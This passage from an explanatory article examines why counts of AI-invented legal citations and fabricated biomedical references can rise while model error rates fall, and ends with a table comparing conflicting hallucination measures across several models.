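Suppose that in one year lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings and 5% of the drafts contain an invented case. The lawyers miss half of these, and a fifth of the ones they miss are later discovered and recorded in a database. That gives 50 recorded cases. Some years later, lawyers use AI for 200,000 filings in a year, and only 1% of the drafts contain an invented case. Lawyers still miss half, but judges and opponents now know what to look for and discover half of the bad filings, so the database gains 500 cases. The share of drafts with an invented case has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but the number of recorded cases has risen tenfold.

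Lawyers may still be using old or weak models, which would add cases that don't reflect how the newest models perform. A running total of cases can't fall, however much models improve. Yearly figures could fall without any improvement in the models if people grew bored of reporting cases.

A count of cases also doesn't show how bad each one is. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes an episode from June 2026 in which lawyers for an American campaign group were caught citing invented cases, and their corrected brief contained more of them. A database might count this episode once, just as it would count a filing with a single invented citation.

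Fabricated references in biomedical papers have also increased when measured as a rate instead of a count. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a study by researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere, which found that the rate had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. The researchers consider language models a likely cause. The rate covers all papers, including those written without AI, so it can rise as more authors use AI. If models now invented references a fifth as often as in 2023, a twelvefold rise would require 60 times as many AI-supplied references to reach print unchecked.

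Such figures are still worth collecting, since harm depends on how many people use a model and how carefully they check its output. An evaluator could check every citation in a random sample of each year's filings to see whether lawyers and models together are improving. To test the models alone, the evaluator would have to give old and new ones the same legal questions.

### The cases compared

The table below sets out the main disagreements.

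| Case | One measure | Another measure | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 on PersonQA | Accuracy rose from 47% to 59% | Hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33% | o3 appears to have declined far fewer questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Rate fell by 66% in OpenAI's first figures | Rate fell by 79% in its second figures | OpenAI revised both models' results, and small rates are sensitive to small revisions |
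| GPT-5.2 Thinking on two tests | 0.8% of claims wrong on prompts like ChatGPT conversations | 53.8% average rate on HalluHard without search | HalluHard asks about obscure subjects and also counts claims that their citations don't support |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 on HalluHard | GPT-5.2 better without search, 53.8% to 60.0% | Claude better with search, 30.2% to 38.2% | Search helped Claude's claims match their sources much more |
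| References since 2023 | Fake citations fell from 55% to almost none in leading models | With search, 29.5% and 51.6% of two models' research claims lacked support in the cited source | A source can exist without supporting the claim, and the second test used older models |
| Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions, low to high effort | Rate fell from 46.2% to 44.8% | Hallucinated claims in the sample rose from about 547 to 651 | The model made more claims |
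| Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B on LongFact++ | Unsupported claims at the start fell from 63.0% to 11.1% | Relative increase by the end rose from 13.9% to 152.8% | The larger model does worsen faster, but a low starting rate also inflates the ratio |
| Invented cases in court filings | Leading models rarely invent references | Sanctions in over 2,000 court cases | Use and detection can grow faster than error rates fall, and a running total never falls |
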